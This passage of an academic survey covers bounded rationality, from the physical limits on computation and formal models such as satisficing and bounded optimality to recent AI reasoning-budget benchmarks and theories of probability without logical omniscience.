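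However, Cohen and colleagues' agent is uncomputable, and they report that no computable agent can match it, even one that acts at random. If the agent is a deterministic program, an environment can run a copy of it and give a reward of 1 only when the agent does something different from the copy. The agent then gets no reward, when it could have had the maximum at every step. Such a program fails even if it only has to do well on average. Leike (2016) showed in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with an anytime algorithm can do well on average, but again the algorithm doesn't indicate when to stop computing.

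### What physics allows

These theorems would not limit a physical agent that could compute without end, so the argument also depends on physical systems being finite. Li derives a limit from Landauer's principle, which states that erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B × T × ln 2 joules of heat, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Dividing an agent's power supply by this quantity gives the maximum number of bits it can erase per second. At room temperature, an agent running on one watt can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per second.

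Shannon estimated that chess has 10¹²⁰ lines of play. Suppose, very generously, that a computer could follow each line to its end using only the energy needed to erase one bit. With the Sun's entire output, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, it could follow about 10⁴⁷ lines per second. Over the 14 billion years since the Big Bang, it would have covered about 6 × 10⁶⁴ lines, less than one in 10⁵⁵ of the total.

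Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy only for erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in theory avoid it. A more general limit comes from the energy in matter. Hans Bremermann proposed one in the 1960s, and in 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. At that rate, a computer with the mass of the Earth would still need about 10³⁷ years to perform 10¹²⁰ operations.

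Physics does not rule out solving chess. Different lines of play often lead to the same position, and John Tromp estimates that there are only about 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. A computer could work backwards through these positions instead of following every line. If each position took one erasure, a one-gigawatt data centre would need more than 40 million years to do this, but the Sun emits enough energy for it in a few milliseconds. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far more than the roughly 10¹²⁰ operations that Lloyd later estimated the observable universe could have performed since it began.

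Even for Go, these numbers rule out only an exhaustive search, since there might be a shortcut. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that no general shortcut exists for chess on ever larger boards, because the time needed for perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board. The physical limits establish that every agent is finite, but we need results like this one to show that a finite agent will run short of computing power.

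### Are the hard cases realistic?

Cooper's theorem concerns the worst case, and an agent might never meet it. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* notes that inference on some classes of network takes much less than exponential time. Lattimore and Hutter raise a similar doubt about their own proof. The environment that defeats a program is roughly as complex as the program and works against it at every step, and the world does not generally seem to be like that. They make an exception for environments that contain another learning agent, where each side might have to become ever more complex to keep up with the other.

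People also create hard cases on purpose. A 256-bit encryption key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far more than the Sun could have tried in the calculation above. Because the software picks the key at random, a typical key is about as hard to find as any other. If an intercepted message is long enough to determine the key, the ideal agent can read it immediately, because it knows every consequence of its evidence. As far as anyone knows, no physical agent could do so without stealing the key or finding a flaw in the system. Even a fairly ordinary environment can therefore demand more computation than an agent has if it contains people with secrets, though this too assumes that nobody will find a shortcut.

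A more practical objection is that approximate answers are usually good enough. This does not rebut the argument, because an agent that settles for approximations has already fallen short of the ideal, but it is a good reply to anyone who thinks that limited agents must perform badly. An agent may not even need to calculate probabilities. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* notes that, under reasonable assumptions, a computer can efficiently draw samples from some distributions whose probabilities it cannot efficiently calculate. A doctor could act on a few thousand simulated patients without knowing the exact probability. The shortfall can still be large, since a cryptographic key with half its bits wrong is useless.

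The objection from simple environments is stronger. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) describes agents that eventually behave optimally in any finite class of environments. Cohen and colleagues say that their agent would be computable if it had only finitely many environments to consider. An agent in a small enough world might therefore have all the computing power it could use. But general intelligence calls for a wide range of environments, and if that range includes ever larger boards, networks or keys, it will eventually exceed what any particular machine can handle. So an agent may well have enough resources for every environment it actually meets without having enough for all those it could meet.

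### Stronger computers

Quantum computers would loosen some of these limits. A quantum search needs roughly the square root of the number of steps an ordinary search needs, so finding a 256-bit key would take about 3 × 10³⁸ steps instead of 10⁷⁷. Researchers do not expect quantum computers to solve NP-hard problems quickly in general. Quantum computers also cannot compute anything that an ordinary computer could not compute with enough time and memory, so undecidable problems remain undecidable.

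A machine that completed infinitely many steps in a finite time could determine whether any given program halts. There is no known physical way to build one, but that does not prove it impossible. Lattimore and Hutter describe the claim that the universe is computable as an assumption that rests on an unprovable thesis.

Even such a machine might not let an agent escape computational limits for long. The environments that defeat computable agents do so by running a copy of the agent. Lattimore and Hutter note that this generally fails against an uncomputable agent, because the environment would have to be uncomputable too. But if physics allowed agents to contain these machines, it would presumably allow environments to contain them as well, and those environments could then use the same construction against the more powerful agents.

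### What more computing power can change

Ordinary increases in computing power let agents settle logical facts that were previously beyond them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test of this ability for the research institute Epoch AI. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Five AI models each had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. To succeed, a model had to write a proof or disproof that the proof-checking software Lean could verify.

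A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, for $218 and $247, and the other four models resolved none. Epoch's software had underestimated Astra's prices, so each failed attempt could cost more than $500. To correct for this, Adamczewski and Bloom excluded a third solution that had cost $405.

Epoch also gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets. Across all attempts, it resolved five of the 68 conjectures, compared with two in the main test, at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000. These figures don't show how much a larger budget helps, because the budgets and the agent's set-up varied, some conjectures had more attempts than others, and part of the money went on resolving the same conjecture again, in one case six times. They do suggest that $300 was too little for some conjectures that Astra could resolve. According to the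 benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had been solved by someone by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

Having to use Lean makes the test harder than the mathematics alone would. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean. A larger budget can help with this kind of work, as it can with a deeper search in chess or a larger belief network.

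More computing power helps much less when the work grows exponentially. If each extra variable doubles the time a calculation takes, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more variables. More computing power also cannot replace an observation the agent never made, such as what happens after a long enough stretch of going down, or provide an algorithm for an undecidable problem. Adamczewski and Bloom mention that a conjecture on their list could turn out to be independent of Lean's axioms. Neither it nor its negation would then have a proof from those axioms, so no budget would be large enough to resolve it in their test.

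## Formal models of agents with limited computation

An agent that sometimes runs short of computing power still has to make decisions, so we need an account of how it should use the power it has. Researchers have proposed several since the 1950s, often to fix a fault in an earlier one. In some accounts, the agent itself works out how best to use its resources. In others, a designer or evolution does this in advance, so the agent may not need beliefs, goals or probabilities of its own.

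### Satisficing

In the 1950s, Herbert Simon, an economist and later a pioneer of AI, suggested that a limited agent should set an aspiration level, examine options one at a time and take the first that reaches it, rather than look for the best option. He called this satisficing. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone who wants to win at least $5 and can pick one of seven gambles. If the second gamble always pays between $5.50 and $9.75, the person may take it without looking at the remaining five.

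This agent has to recognise when an option is good enough, but it needs no credences and no utility function that ranks all the options. The difficulty is how to set the aspiration level. Suppose a flat hunter scores flats from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely, and each viewing carries a penalty of 2 points. With an 80-point flat on offer, another viewing has a one-in-five chance of finding a better one, and the improvement would average 10 points. The expected gain is therefore 2 points, which equals the penalty, so the flat hunter should accept anything above 80 and reject anything below it. If the penalty were only half a point, the right level would be 90.

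To set the aspiration level this way, someone must know the distribution of scores and the cost of a viewing, then do the calculation. Russell and Subramanian add that work on satisficing allowed no change to the agent's design other than adjusting this level. A flat hunter might do better, for example, by sorting the listings before viewing any, which adjusting the level cannot achieve.

### The cost of deliberation

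In 1971, I. J. Good proposed a more general standard, "type II" rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". He contrasted it with the ideal agent's "type I" rationality.

An agent can apply this by asking, at each moment, whether to think a little longer. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) gives the usual definition of a computation's value, which is the expected improvement in the decision minus what the agent loses by deliberating. Suppose a chess player has found a decent move and estimates a 10 percent chance of finding a better one with another minute of thought, which would raise the chance of winning by 5 percentage points. Thinking for that minute raises the chance of winning by half a percentage point on average. If the minute would add more than that later in the game, the player should move now.

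But estimating these numbers also takes computation. Good applied his standard to chess programs. Russell and Subramanian take this to mean that a type II rational program would examine whichever lines of play led it to the best move it could find in the time allowed. They point out that working out which lines those are could take an extremely large amount of computation. Good's own procedure for choosing lines was nearly practical but far from optimal.

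*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) states the difficulty formally. The ideal agent chooses the policy π that maximises U(π). A type II agent maximises U′(π) = U(π) − C(π), where C(π) is the cost of evaluating the policy. This is the ideal agent's problem with a different function. Solving it has its own cost, C′(π), which the agent should also subtract, and so on without end. Each new problem is typically harder than the one before.

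An agent can stop the regress by following a fixed rule, such as thinking for three minutes about every move. Chess programs have long used simple rules to limit how far ahead they look, and Ortega and colleagues agree that agents can usefully reason about their own reasoning. But Good's standard applies to one decision at a time, and for almost any decision some other amount of thought would have been better. The standard therefore cannot explain why following the rule is rational.

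### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian's 1995 solution was to judge whole programs instead of single decisions. They begin with the *agent function*, which maps every possible history of inputs to an action. It describes only what the agent does, which may be nothing while the agent is still thinking. Running a *program* l on a *machine* M produces an agent function, written Agent(l, M). At each time step, the machine takes in an input, updates its memory and produces an action.

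The *feasible set* contains every agent function that some program can produce on the machine:

Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that M can run }

Feasibility is a stricter requirement on a function than computability, because the machine has to produce each action at the right time. Perfect chess, for example, is computable, but a program that searched every line would lose on time under tournament rules.

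Let V(f, **E**) be the expected utility of an agent function f in a set of environments **E**, given a probability for each environment. The ideal agent has the function with the highest V of all, whether or not it is feasible. A program l is bounded-optimal for M and **E** if

V(Agent(l, M), **E**) ≥ V(Agent(l′, M), **E**) for every program l′ that M can run.

This definition avoids the regress because the time the program spends deciding what to think about is part of its running time. If that delays an action and the delay does harm, V is already lower, so no separate penalty is needed. The best program can include a rule such as thinking for three minutes about every move, even if that rule is poor for some moves.

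A bounded-optimal program always exists, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. Finding it is hard because there are so many candidates. For a computer with eight megabytes of memory, the number of possible programs has about 20 million digits, and Russell and Subramanian say they have not yet found the best one for chess.

The utility function and the probabilities in this definition belong to the designer, who uses them to compare programs. Russell and Subramanian do not require a program to contain an explicit utility function, and a bounded-optimal program may hold no credences.

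### Three rules and an uncertain deadline

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the definition with a machine that runs decision rules in a fixed order. Each rule takes a certain time to recommend an action, and its quality is the expected reward from that action. When the deadline arrives, the machine takes the action recommended by the best rule it has completed. If it has completed none, it receives no reward.

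In the example, rule A has a quality of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, rule B has a quality of 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and rule C has a quality of 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds.

If the machine runs A, B and C in turn, it finishes A after 2 seconds and B after 7. It would need 14 seconds to finish C, so C never contributes. With probability 0.5, the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, when only A's answer is ready, and with probability 0.3 it falls after B is finished. The sequence is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running only C, the rule with the highest quality, is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because the machine then has an answer only if the deadline falls after 7 seconds.

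C does worse because 70 percent of the time the machine has nothing ready when the deadline arrives. However, B alone is also worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so in this example the sequence does not beat every rule used alone. Running A before B gains 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 from deadlines that fall while B is running, but delaying B by 2 seconds loses 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If A took 1 second, running A and then B would be worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.30, which is more than any rule is worth alone.

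A sequence is worthwhile because the deadline is uncertain. Russell and Subramanian prove that if the deadline is known, this kind of machine can do no better than to run the single best rule that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second of running time reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, the machine should run the single rule with the highest quality after that reduction.

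They also simulated a mail sorter that has to read the postcode on each letter before the next arrives. The designer can choose from 40 neural networks, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds, and the slower ones are more accurate. Performance peaked at about six letters a minute for both the best sequence of networks and the best single network, and at that rate the sequence did about 7 percent better on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became less predictable. The sorter needs no probabilities for when the next letter will arrive, because the designer has already used them to choose the sequence.

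### Asymptotic bounded optimality

Being the very best program for one particular machine is a demanding standard, and Russell and Subramanian doubted that it would lead to many general results. They therefore proposed a looser one. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l gets on machine M in any environment of complexity n. The program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that

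V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n > n₀

where kM is a version of the machine that is k times faster, or has k times as much memory. In other words, once environments are complex enough, a machine that is better by some fixed factor is all the program needs to do at least as well as any rival. Computer scientists ignore constant factors in the same way when they compare algorithms. The standard means little if k is enormous.

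A single program can meet this looser standard under many kinds of time pressure. Russell and Subramanian build one by joining the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on, in sequence. With the three rules above, the combined program does nothing, then runs A twice, then runs C. On a machine four times as fast, it gives A's answer after 0.5 seconds and C's after 2.75. On the original machine, running A and then B gives A's answer after 2 seconds and B's after 7. The combined program on the faster machine therefore does at least as well whenever the deadline falls.

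A fourfold increase in speed is enough because each deadline is twice the previous one. For any time t beyond the first second, the first deadline at or after t is less than 2t. All the runs up to and including the one with that deadline take less than 4t in total, so a machine four times as fast can finish them by t.

### Who finds the best program?

One could object that bounded optimality only moves the ideal agent's calculation to the designer. To find the best chess program for a given computer, the designer would have to compare a vast number of programs against every likely opponent, which could easily be harder than finding the best move in a single position. If the designer also has limited computing power, we seem to need a theory of bounded-optimal designers, which restarts the regress.

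Bounded optimality is a standard that a program can meet even if nobody can identify that program. Similarly, a shortest route through a hundred cities exists whether or not anyone has found it, and a traveller could follow it by luck. By contrast, no program meets the ideal agent's standard outside trivial environments. Lieder and Griffiths likewise describe bounded optimality as attainable by definition.

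Unlike the agent, a designer can also work before any deadline applies, and one good program can then make millions of decisions. For machines that run rules in sequence, Russell and Subramanian give a method for finding the best sequence. The computation it needs grows only with the square of the number of rules multiplied by their total running time. An imperfect designer may be good enough. Suppose a learning procedure finds rules whose quality is within ε of the best for their running times, and estimates their quality to within δ. Russell and Subramanian prove that the resulting program's value is then within ε + 2δ of the optimum.

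This answers the objection to bounded optimality as a standard but doesn't help much with building a general agent, because these results apply only to very simple machines. The definition also relies on fixed probabilities for the environments. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that if an agent learns and its program is too small, there may be no stable best design, and the agent may have to keep rewriting itself. The designer still reasons about utilities and probabilities as the ideal agent does, but the agent doesn't have to.

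### Resource-rational analysis

Lieder and Griffiths apply bounded optimality to people. In their model, the resource-rational mind is the one with the highest expected utility over a lifetime, out of all the minds that a human brain could support. To make this manageable, they divide life into episodes and look for the best heuristic, or simple mental procedure, for each:

h* = argmax over h of { E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)] }

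Here h ranges over the heuristics the brain can carry out, u(result) is the utility of the resulting decision, t is the time the heuristic takes, ρ is the mental resources it uses, and λ is what those resources would be worth if the person used them for something else.

The formula looks much like Good's, and a person who tried to solve it before every decision would face the same regress. Lieder and Griffiths hold that people never have to do this. They believe that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found a good heuristic for most decisions. They do not expect people's heuristics to be perfect, because these processes are also limited.

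The theory attributes beliefs and preferences to people, because the formula depends on what a person believes and values. But the heuristic may not use probabilities. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that applying Bayes' theorem is not one of the mind's basic operations, though counting and remembering may be.

On this view, satisficing can be the solution to an optimisation problem that someone or something other than the agent has solved. Lieder and Griffiths cite a 2011 result by Andrew Caplin and colleagues that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is bounded-optimal for some problems in which gathering information uses up resources. Other findings fit this view less well. A 2014 study by Philip Holmes and Jonathan Cohen found that people making simple visual judgements, such as whether more dots were moving left or right, gathered more information before answering than the best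 trade-off between speed and accuracy required.

One objection to this approach is that it can make any behaviour look optimal. Ortega and colleagues note that we can always construct an objective that a given policy maximises. When a resource-rational model makes a wrong prediction, researchers may revise the mental operations they assumed or the resources those operations use, and with enough revisions almost any model will fit. Lieder and Griffiths present the approach as a way to turn assumptions into precise models, not as a complete theory of the mind. They also allow researchers to conclude that people fall short of the optimum, provided that the assumed limits are a reasonable reading of the evidence. This is a fair safeguard, but it is much stronger when researchers measure the limits independently of the behaviour they want to explain.

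*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) also distinguishes its analysis from resource-rational models, which generally take a mental limitation as given and predict its effects, such as when people stop thinking or what they ignore. The paper analyzes what a computational procedure can carry out, so it is closer to the hardness results on exact and approximate inference.

### Information costs

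Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, leave out both the designer and most of the details of the machine. Their agent starts with a probability p₀(x) of choosing each option x, perhaps from habit, and deliberation changes this to p(x). The new probabilities maximise

Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log( p(x) / p₀(x) )

The first sum is expected utility. The second is an information cost, which is zero if the agent keeps its original probabilities and rises as it moves away from them. The number β represents the agent's resources, so information is cheap when β is large. The solution is

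p(x) = p₀(x) e^(βU(x)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an agent has two options with utilities 1 and 0 and starts out equally likely to choose either. If β is 0, deliberation leaves these probabilities unchanged. If β is 2, the agent chooses the better option with probability 0.88, and if β is 5, with probability 0.99. As β grows without limit, the agent approaches perfect rationality. Its choice also depends on habit. If it starts with a probability of 0.9 of choosing the worse option and β is 2, it chooses the better one with probability 0.45.

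Ortega and Braun derive a logarithmic cost from three assumptions: the cost of reaching an outcome depends only on its probability p, less probable outcomes cost more, and the costs of successive steps add. Since the probabilities of successive steps multiply, the cost must be a multiple of −log p.

An agent that tried to solve the formula directly would face a harder problem than the ideal agent does. Ortega and Braun conclude that the agent must not be able to reason about its own limits. It searches at random until its resources run out, and an observer assigns probabilities to its choices.

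In the two-option example, an agent can match the formula without calculating it. It draws an option at random, always accepts the better one, and accepts the worse one with probability e⁻², or about 0.135. If it rejects an option, it draws again. This agent ends up with the better option 88 percent of the time. It must be able to score each option it draws, and its starting habits affect which options it draws, but it needs no credences about the world. Ortega and colleagues simulated a similar search through a million options. The search time depended on how selective the agent was and how common good options were, but not on the total number of options.

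These models describe computation rather indirectly. Finding a one-in-a-thousand option by random search takes about 1,000 draws, and finding a one-in-a-million option takes about 1,000,000, yet the second has only twice the information cost of the first. Ortega and Braun leave the connection between information cost and ordinary measures of time and memory to future work. The simplest version of the random search model also assumes that the agent can score any option in a fixed number of steps. It therefore leaves out the logical uncertainty of a chess player, who has only a few dozen moves to consider but finds it hard to work out how good each one is.

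### Games with costly computation

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) extends the idea to game theory, where each player's result also depends on what the others do. Each player picks a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer program, to play for them. The payoff depends on the machines' actions and their complexity, such as running time or program length.

In Halpern and Pass's first example, a single player sees a random odd number and has to say whether it is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong answer loses $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. If computation didn't reduce the payoff, the player should always work out the answer. Halpern and Pass expect most people to take the safe dollar once the number is long enough, since answering is worth more on average only if the player is more than 99.9 percent sure. But primes become rarer as numbers get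 longer, and beyond about 2,900 binary digits, fewer than one odd number in 1,000 is prime. A player who chooses a machine that always answers "not prime" then earns more on average than the safe dollar, with almost no computation. The machine can do this without any beliefs, although the player needs to know how rare primes are to choose it.

Halpern and Pass do not count the computation players use to work out which machine is best. They say that this suits players who have learned from experience or analysis how the machines behave. The objection that bounded optimality moves the ideal calculation to the designer therefore also applies to these players.

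Penalties for computation can also overturn standard results. In rock-paper-scissors, the only Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching strategy, is for both players to choose at random. Suppose that a random strategy reduces a player's payoff by a larger penalty than a fixed one. A player who chooses at random could then do just as well in the game by always making one of the same choices, and would avoid the extra penalty. But if a player always chooses rock, the opponent will choose paper, the first player will then switch to scissors, and so on. The game therefore has no equilibrium. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014) notes that an equilibrium is guaranteed if randomising carries no penalty and all the relevant probabilities are computable.

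In an earlier paper, *I Don't Want to Think about it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) apply the same approach to single agents. They show that when computation lowers an agent's utility, the agent can show familiar biases, such as giving more weight to evidence that arrives early. The same mechanism could cause these biases in people, but the result does not establish that it does.

### Recent work on AI agents

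Since 2025, researchers have applied these models to AI systems, which can often use more computation on a problem by reasoning longer before answering. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that computer science needs new concepts for programs that pursue goals with limited resources. For example, an operating system can limit how much memory a program uses, but it cannot represent whether the program's goal justifies the resources needed to continue. Foster's agents have goals while they are running, which a bounded-optimal program might not. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, offer a framework that models how an agent forms memories, which lets them drop the usual assumption that the agent forms its beliefs rationally.

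*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) applies the value of computation to language models: a model should continue only while the expected improvement from another unit of reasoning outweighs the computation it uses. A long attempt that ends in a wrong answer may still have been justified, since it may have had a good chance of success. The paper therefore proposes an experiment that gives the same model randomly chosen reasoning budgets for the same question. If accuracy rises with the budget, the extra computation helps on average, though the improvement may be too small to justify the computation used.

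*$R^3$-Bench* (2026) gives a model several problems with one shared budget, so whatever it uses on one problem is unavailable for the others. The benchmark assesses resource-rational behaviour by whether the model changes strategy in response to new evidence and the remaining budget, so a high total score on the problems would not be enough to pass. In tests of six leading models, doing substantive work on many of the problems did not imply resource-rational behaviour.

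*Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) measures waste by comparing the work an agent does on a task with the minimum necessary, as judged by an "oracle" that knows what the task requires. The measure can detect an agent that reads a hundred files to correct one spelling mistake. But it is stricter than bounded optimality, because the agent may have to do some work to discover that a task is easy. If a few tasks that look easy have serious hidden problems, the best program for the whole set may check every task, and so do more than the minimum work on most of them.

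## Probability without logical omniscience

Many limited agents can manage without credences, but standard probability theory gives little help to an agent that has credences about logical facts. To be coherent, the agent must be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of pi as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, first published in 1967) begins with the statistician Leonard Savage's remark that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi can comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

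We could simply drop the requirement of coherence, but then nothing would be wrong with being more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. A natural compromise is to say that an agent *respects* the implication from A to B if its credence in A is no higher than its credence in B, and to require respect only for obvious implications. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show that this compromise fails. If A₁ obviously implies A₂, A₂ obviously implies A₃, and so on up to Aₙ, an agent that respects every step has

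q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

where q is its credence. It therefore respects the implication from A₁ to Aₙ, however hard that is to see. A calculation of the 87,653rd digit of pi is a long chain of obvious steps, so an agent that starts out certain and respects all of them must be certain of the digit. Any repair has to break the chain somewhere.

### Coherence over recognised implications

Good suggested in 1950 that the laws of probability should bind a person only where she has recognised the logical relations involved. Hacking developed this idea by treating a proposition as possible for someone unless she knows that it is false. She is required to give a tautology credence 1 only if she knows that it is true, and to add the credences of two propositions only if she knows that they cannot both be true. Hacking also does not assume that someone who knows A, and knows that A implies B, has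 inferred B.

Someone who has not calculated the digit can now have a credence of 0.1 in each of the ten possibilities, because all she knows is that exactly one of them is right. As she calculates, each implication she discovers adds a constraint on her credences. She may have to revise them to satisfy it, but the constraint does not determine how. If her credences in A and B are 0.7 and 0.4 when she discovers that A implies B, she can lower the first to 0.4, raise the second to 0.7, or move both to a value in between.

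This repair breaks the chain at the first step a person has not noticed, so it is too lenient towards people who notice very little. Someone who has never noticed that "sunny and windy" implies "sunny" can be more confident of "sunny and windy" than of "sunny" without breaking any of Hacking's rules. The repair can also be too strict. If someone has checked every line of a long proof, her credence in the conclusion must be as high as her credence in the premises, even if she checked the lines on different days and never followed the proof through.

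### Implications as facts to learn

In 1983, the philosopher Daniel Garber proposed giving sentences of the form "A implies B" their own credences. He was responding to a puzzle about evidence that scientists already have. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915, Einstein found that general relativity accounts for the difference, which physicists regard as strong support for the theory. But the shift was already certain, so its probability was 1 with or without the theory, and Bayes' theorem leaves the credence in the theory unchanged.

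On Garber's account, physicists became more confident in general relativity because they discovered that it implies the shift in Mercury's perihelion. Suppose a physicist in 1915 has a credence of 0.2 in the theory. She thinks that if the theory is true, the probability that it implies the shift is 0.6, and that if the theory is false, the probability is 0.1. When she learns from Einstein's calculation that the theory does imply the shift, her credence in it rises to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08) = 0.6 by an ordinary application of Bayes' theorem.

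Garber connects the new sentences to the old ones mainly by requiring that an agent certain of both A and "A implies B" also be certain of B. This captures little of what "implies" means, because the agent can still be sure that A implies B and that B implies C, yet doubt that A implies C. Garber also still requires certainty of every tautology of propositional logic, so his proposal helps the physicist but not the student with a truth table for a hundred letters.

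### A limited stock of sentences

Haim Gaifman, a philosopher and logician, proposed in 2004 that an agent should assign credences to only a limited set of sentences, and that these credences need to be coherent only as far as limited reasoning about that set can reveal. An agent betting on a digit of pi might have ten sentences in its set, one for each possible digit. The set leaves out the intermediate steps of the calculation, so coherence doesn't force the agent to be certain of the answer. Checking coherence also becomes a finite task.

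The weakness of this approach is that coherence depends on which sentences are in the agent's stock. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in A and 0.3 in C, and has not seen that A implies C. It then starts to consider B, which A obviously implies and which obviously implies C. Its credence in B has to be at least 0.5 and at most 0.3. The agent has to revise its credence in A or C, although it has learned nothing about either except how they relate to B.

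A recent non-probabilistic theory restricts agents to the topics they grasp. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, adapt an example about William III of England, who could consider whether England would avoid a war with France but had no concept of nuclear war. Adding "and England either can or cannot avoid a nuclear war with France" to the claim that England would avoid a war produces a logically equivalent claim, but one about a topic he could not have thought about. Their theory therefore counts him as ignorant of the second claim even if he knows the first. The theory handles missing concepts well, but under its definition nobody who grasps the topic of a tautology is ignorant of whether it is true. It therefore does not count the student as ignorant, because the student understands every letter in the truth table.

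### Impossible worlds

Probability theory usually spreads credence over ways the world could be, and a logical truth holds in all of them. In 1975, the logician Jaakko Hintikka defended adding impossible worlds, whose contradictions are too deep for the agent to notice. An agent can then have a credence of 0.1 that the digit is 7 by assigning a tenth of its probability to worlds where the digit is 7, even if nine tenths or all of the worlds involved are impossible.

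Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2020), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, show how this works for a famous mistake. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice, and asked people to rank some statements about her by likelihood. Most people ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller", though the first implies the second. Suppose someone has a credence of 1/2 in the first and 1/4 in the second, and 3/4 in "Linda is active in the feminist movement". Three worlds can represent this:

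| World | Probability | Feminist | Bank teller | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | true | false | false |
| 2 | 1/4 | true | true | true |
| 3 | 1/4 | false | false | true |

The probabilities add up in the ordinary way. The only inconsistency is in the third world, where "Linda is a feminist and a bank teller" is true but neither "Linda is a feminist" nor "Linda is a bank teller" is.

That world is obviously impossible, and if we allow worlds like it, the model excludes hardly anything. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that with no restriction on which statements are true together, a model with ordinary probabilities can represent any credences, provided the agent handles lotteries sensibly and understands "true no matter what" and "never true".

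Excluding only the worlds with obvious contradictions would still exclude every world in which A₁ is true and Aₙ is not. Somewhere along the chain, such a world must contain a true sentence with an obvious consequence that is not true. The agent may not have looked at that part of the chain, though, so the repair needs some account of where an agent is looking.

### Fragmented minds

Elga and Rayo give each agent several sets of credences. They imagine two people trying to complete an English word that ends in MT and has four letters missing. Both know that "dreamt" is a word and how to spell it, and both would say so if asked, but only one of them thinks of it. Elga and Rayo describe such people with an *access table*, which lists the conditions in which a person might have to choose and gives a coherent set of credences for each. The unsuccessful solver has a high credence in "dreamt" in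 the row where somebody has just mentioned it and a low one in the row where nobody has. In each condition, a rational agent maximises expected utility using the credences in that row.

Different rows can contain different logical information. A competent agent must respect obvious implications between sentences it is attending to, but no single row has to contain every link in a long chain of implications. The credences in each row are over possible worlds, and words such as "and" may work differently in those worlds. An agent can therefore be unsure whether a complicated sentence is true and still have coherent credences over worlds.

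Elga and Rayo's main example is Dr Watson. Professor Moriarty will explode a bomb unless Watson solves a logic problem by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach, and looking at it would take only a tiny effort. An ideal agent is already certain of the answer, so the usual theory implies that Watson would be wrong to make the effort. In the fragmented theory, he is unsure of the answer in the row that governs his choice, so he should look.

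In a second case there is no note. Moriarty's associate offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if this sentence is true, where S is "it is sunny" and W is "it is windy":

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

Watson understands every word of the sentence but cannot grasp it as a whole. Suppose his initial credence in it is 0.2. Buying the bet at once is worth 0.2 × £100 − £5 = £15 on average. If he could first find out whether the sentence was true, he would buy only if it was, which is worth 0.2 × £95 = £19 on average. Working it out first is therefore better if the effort costs him less than £4.

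Watson first attends to "S" and "not W", which makes it obvious when "S and not W" is true. He then attends to that phrase together with "S" and sees that the whole first half is true exactly when it is sunny. By the same method, he finds that "(S and W) or W" is true exactly when it is windy. The sentence therefore requires it to be sunny, windy, and not both. At each step, he updates every row of his table on what has become obvious. His credence in the sentence ends at 0, so he declines the bet.

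This avoids both failures of Hacking's rules, since Watson must respect obvious implications whenever he attends to them but doesn't have to respect the whole chain before he has followed it. It also connects thinking to choice, though Elga and Rayo acknowledge the familiar regress that deciding what to think about also takes thought.

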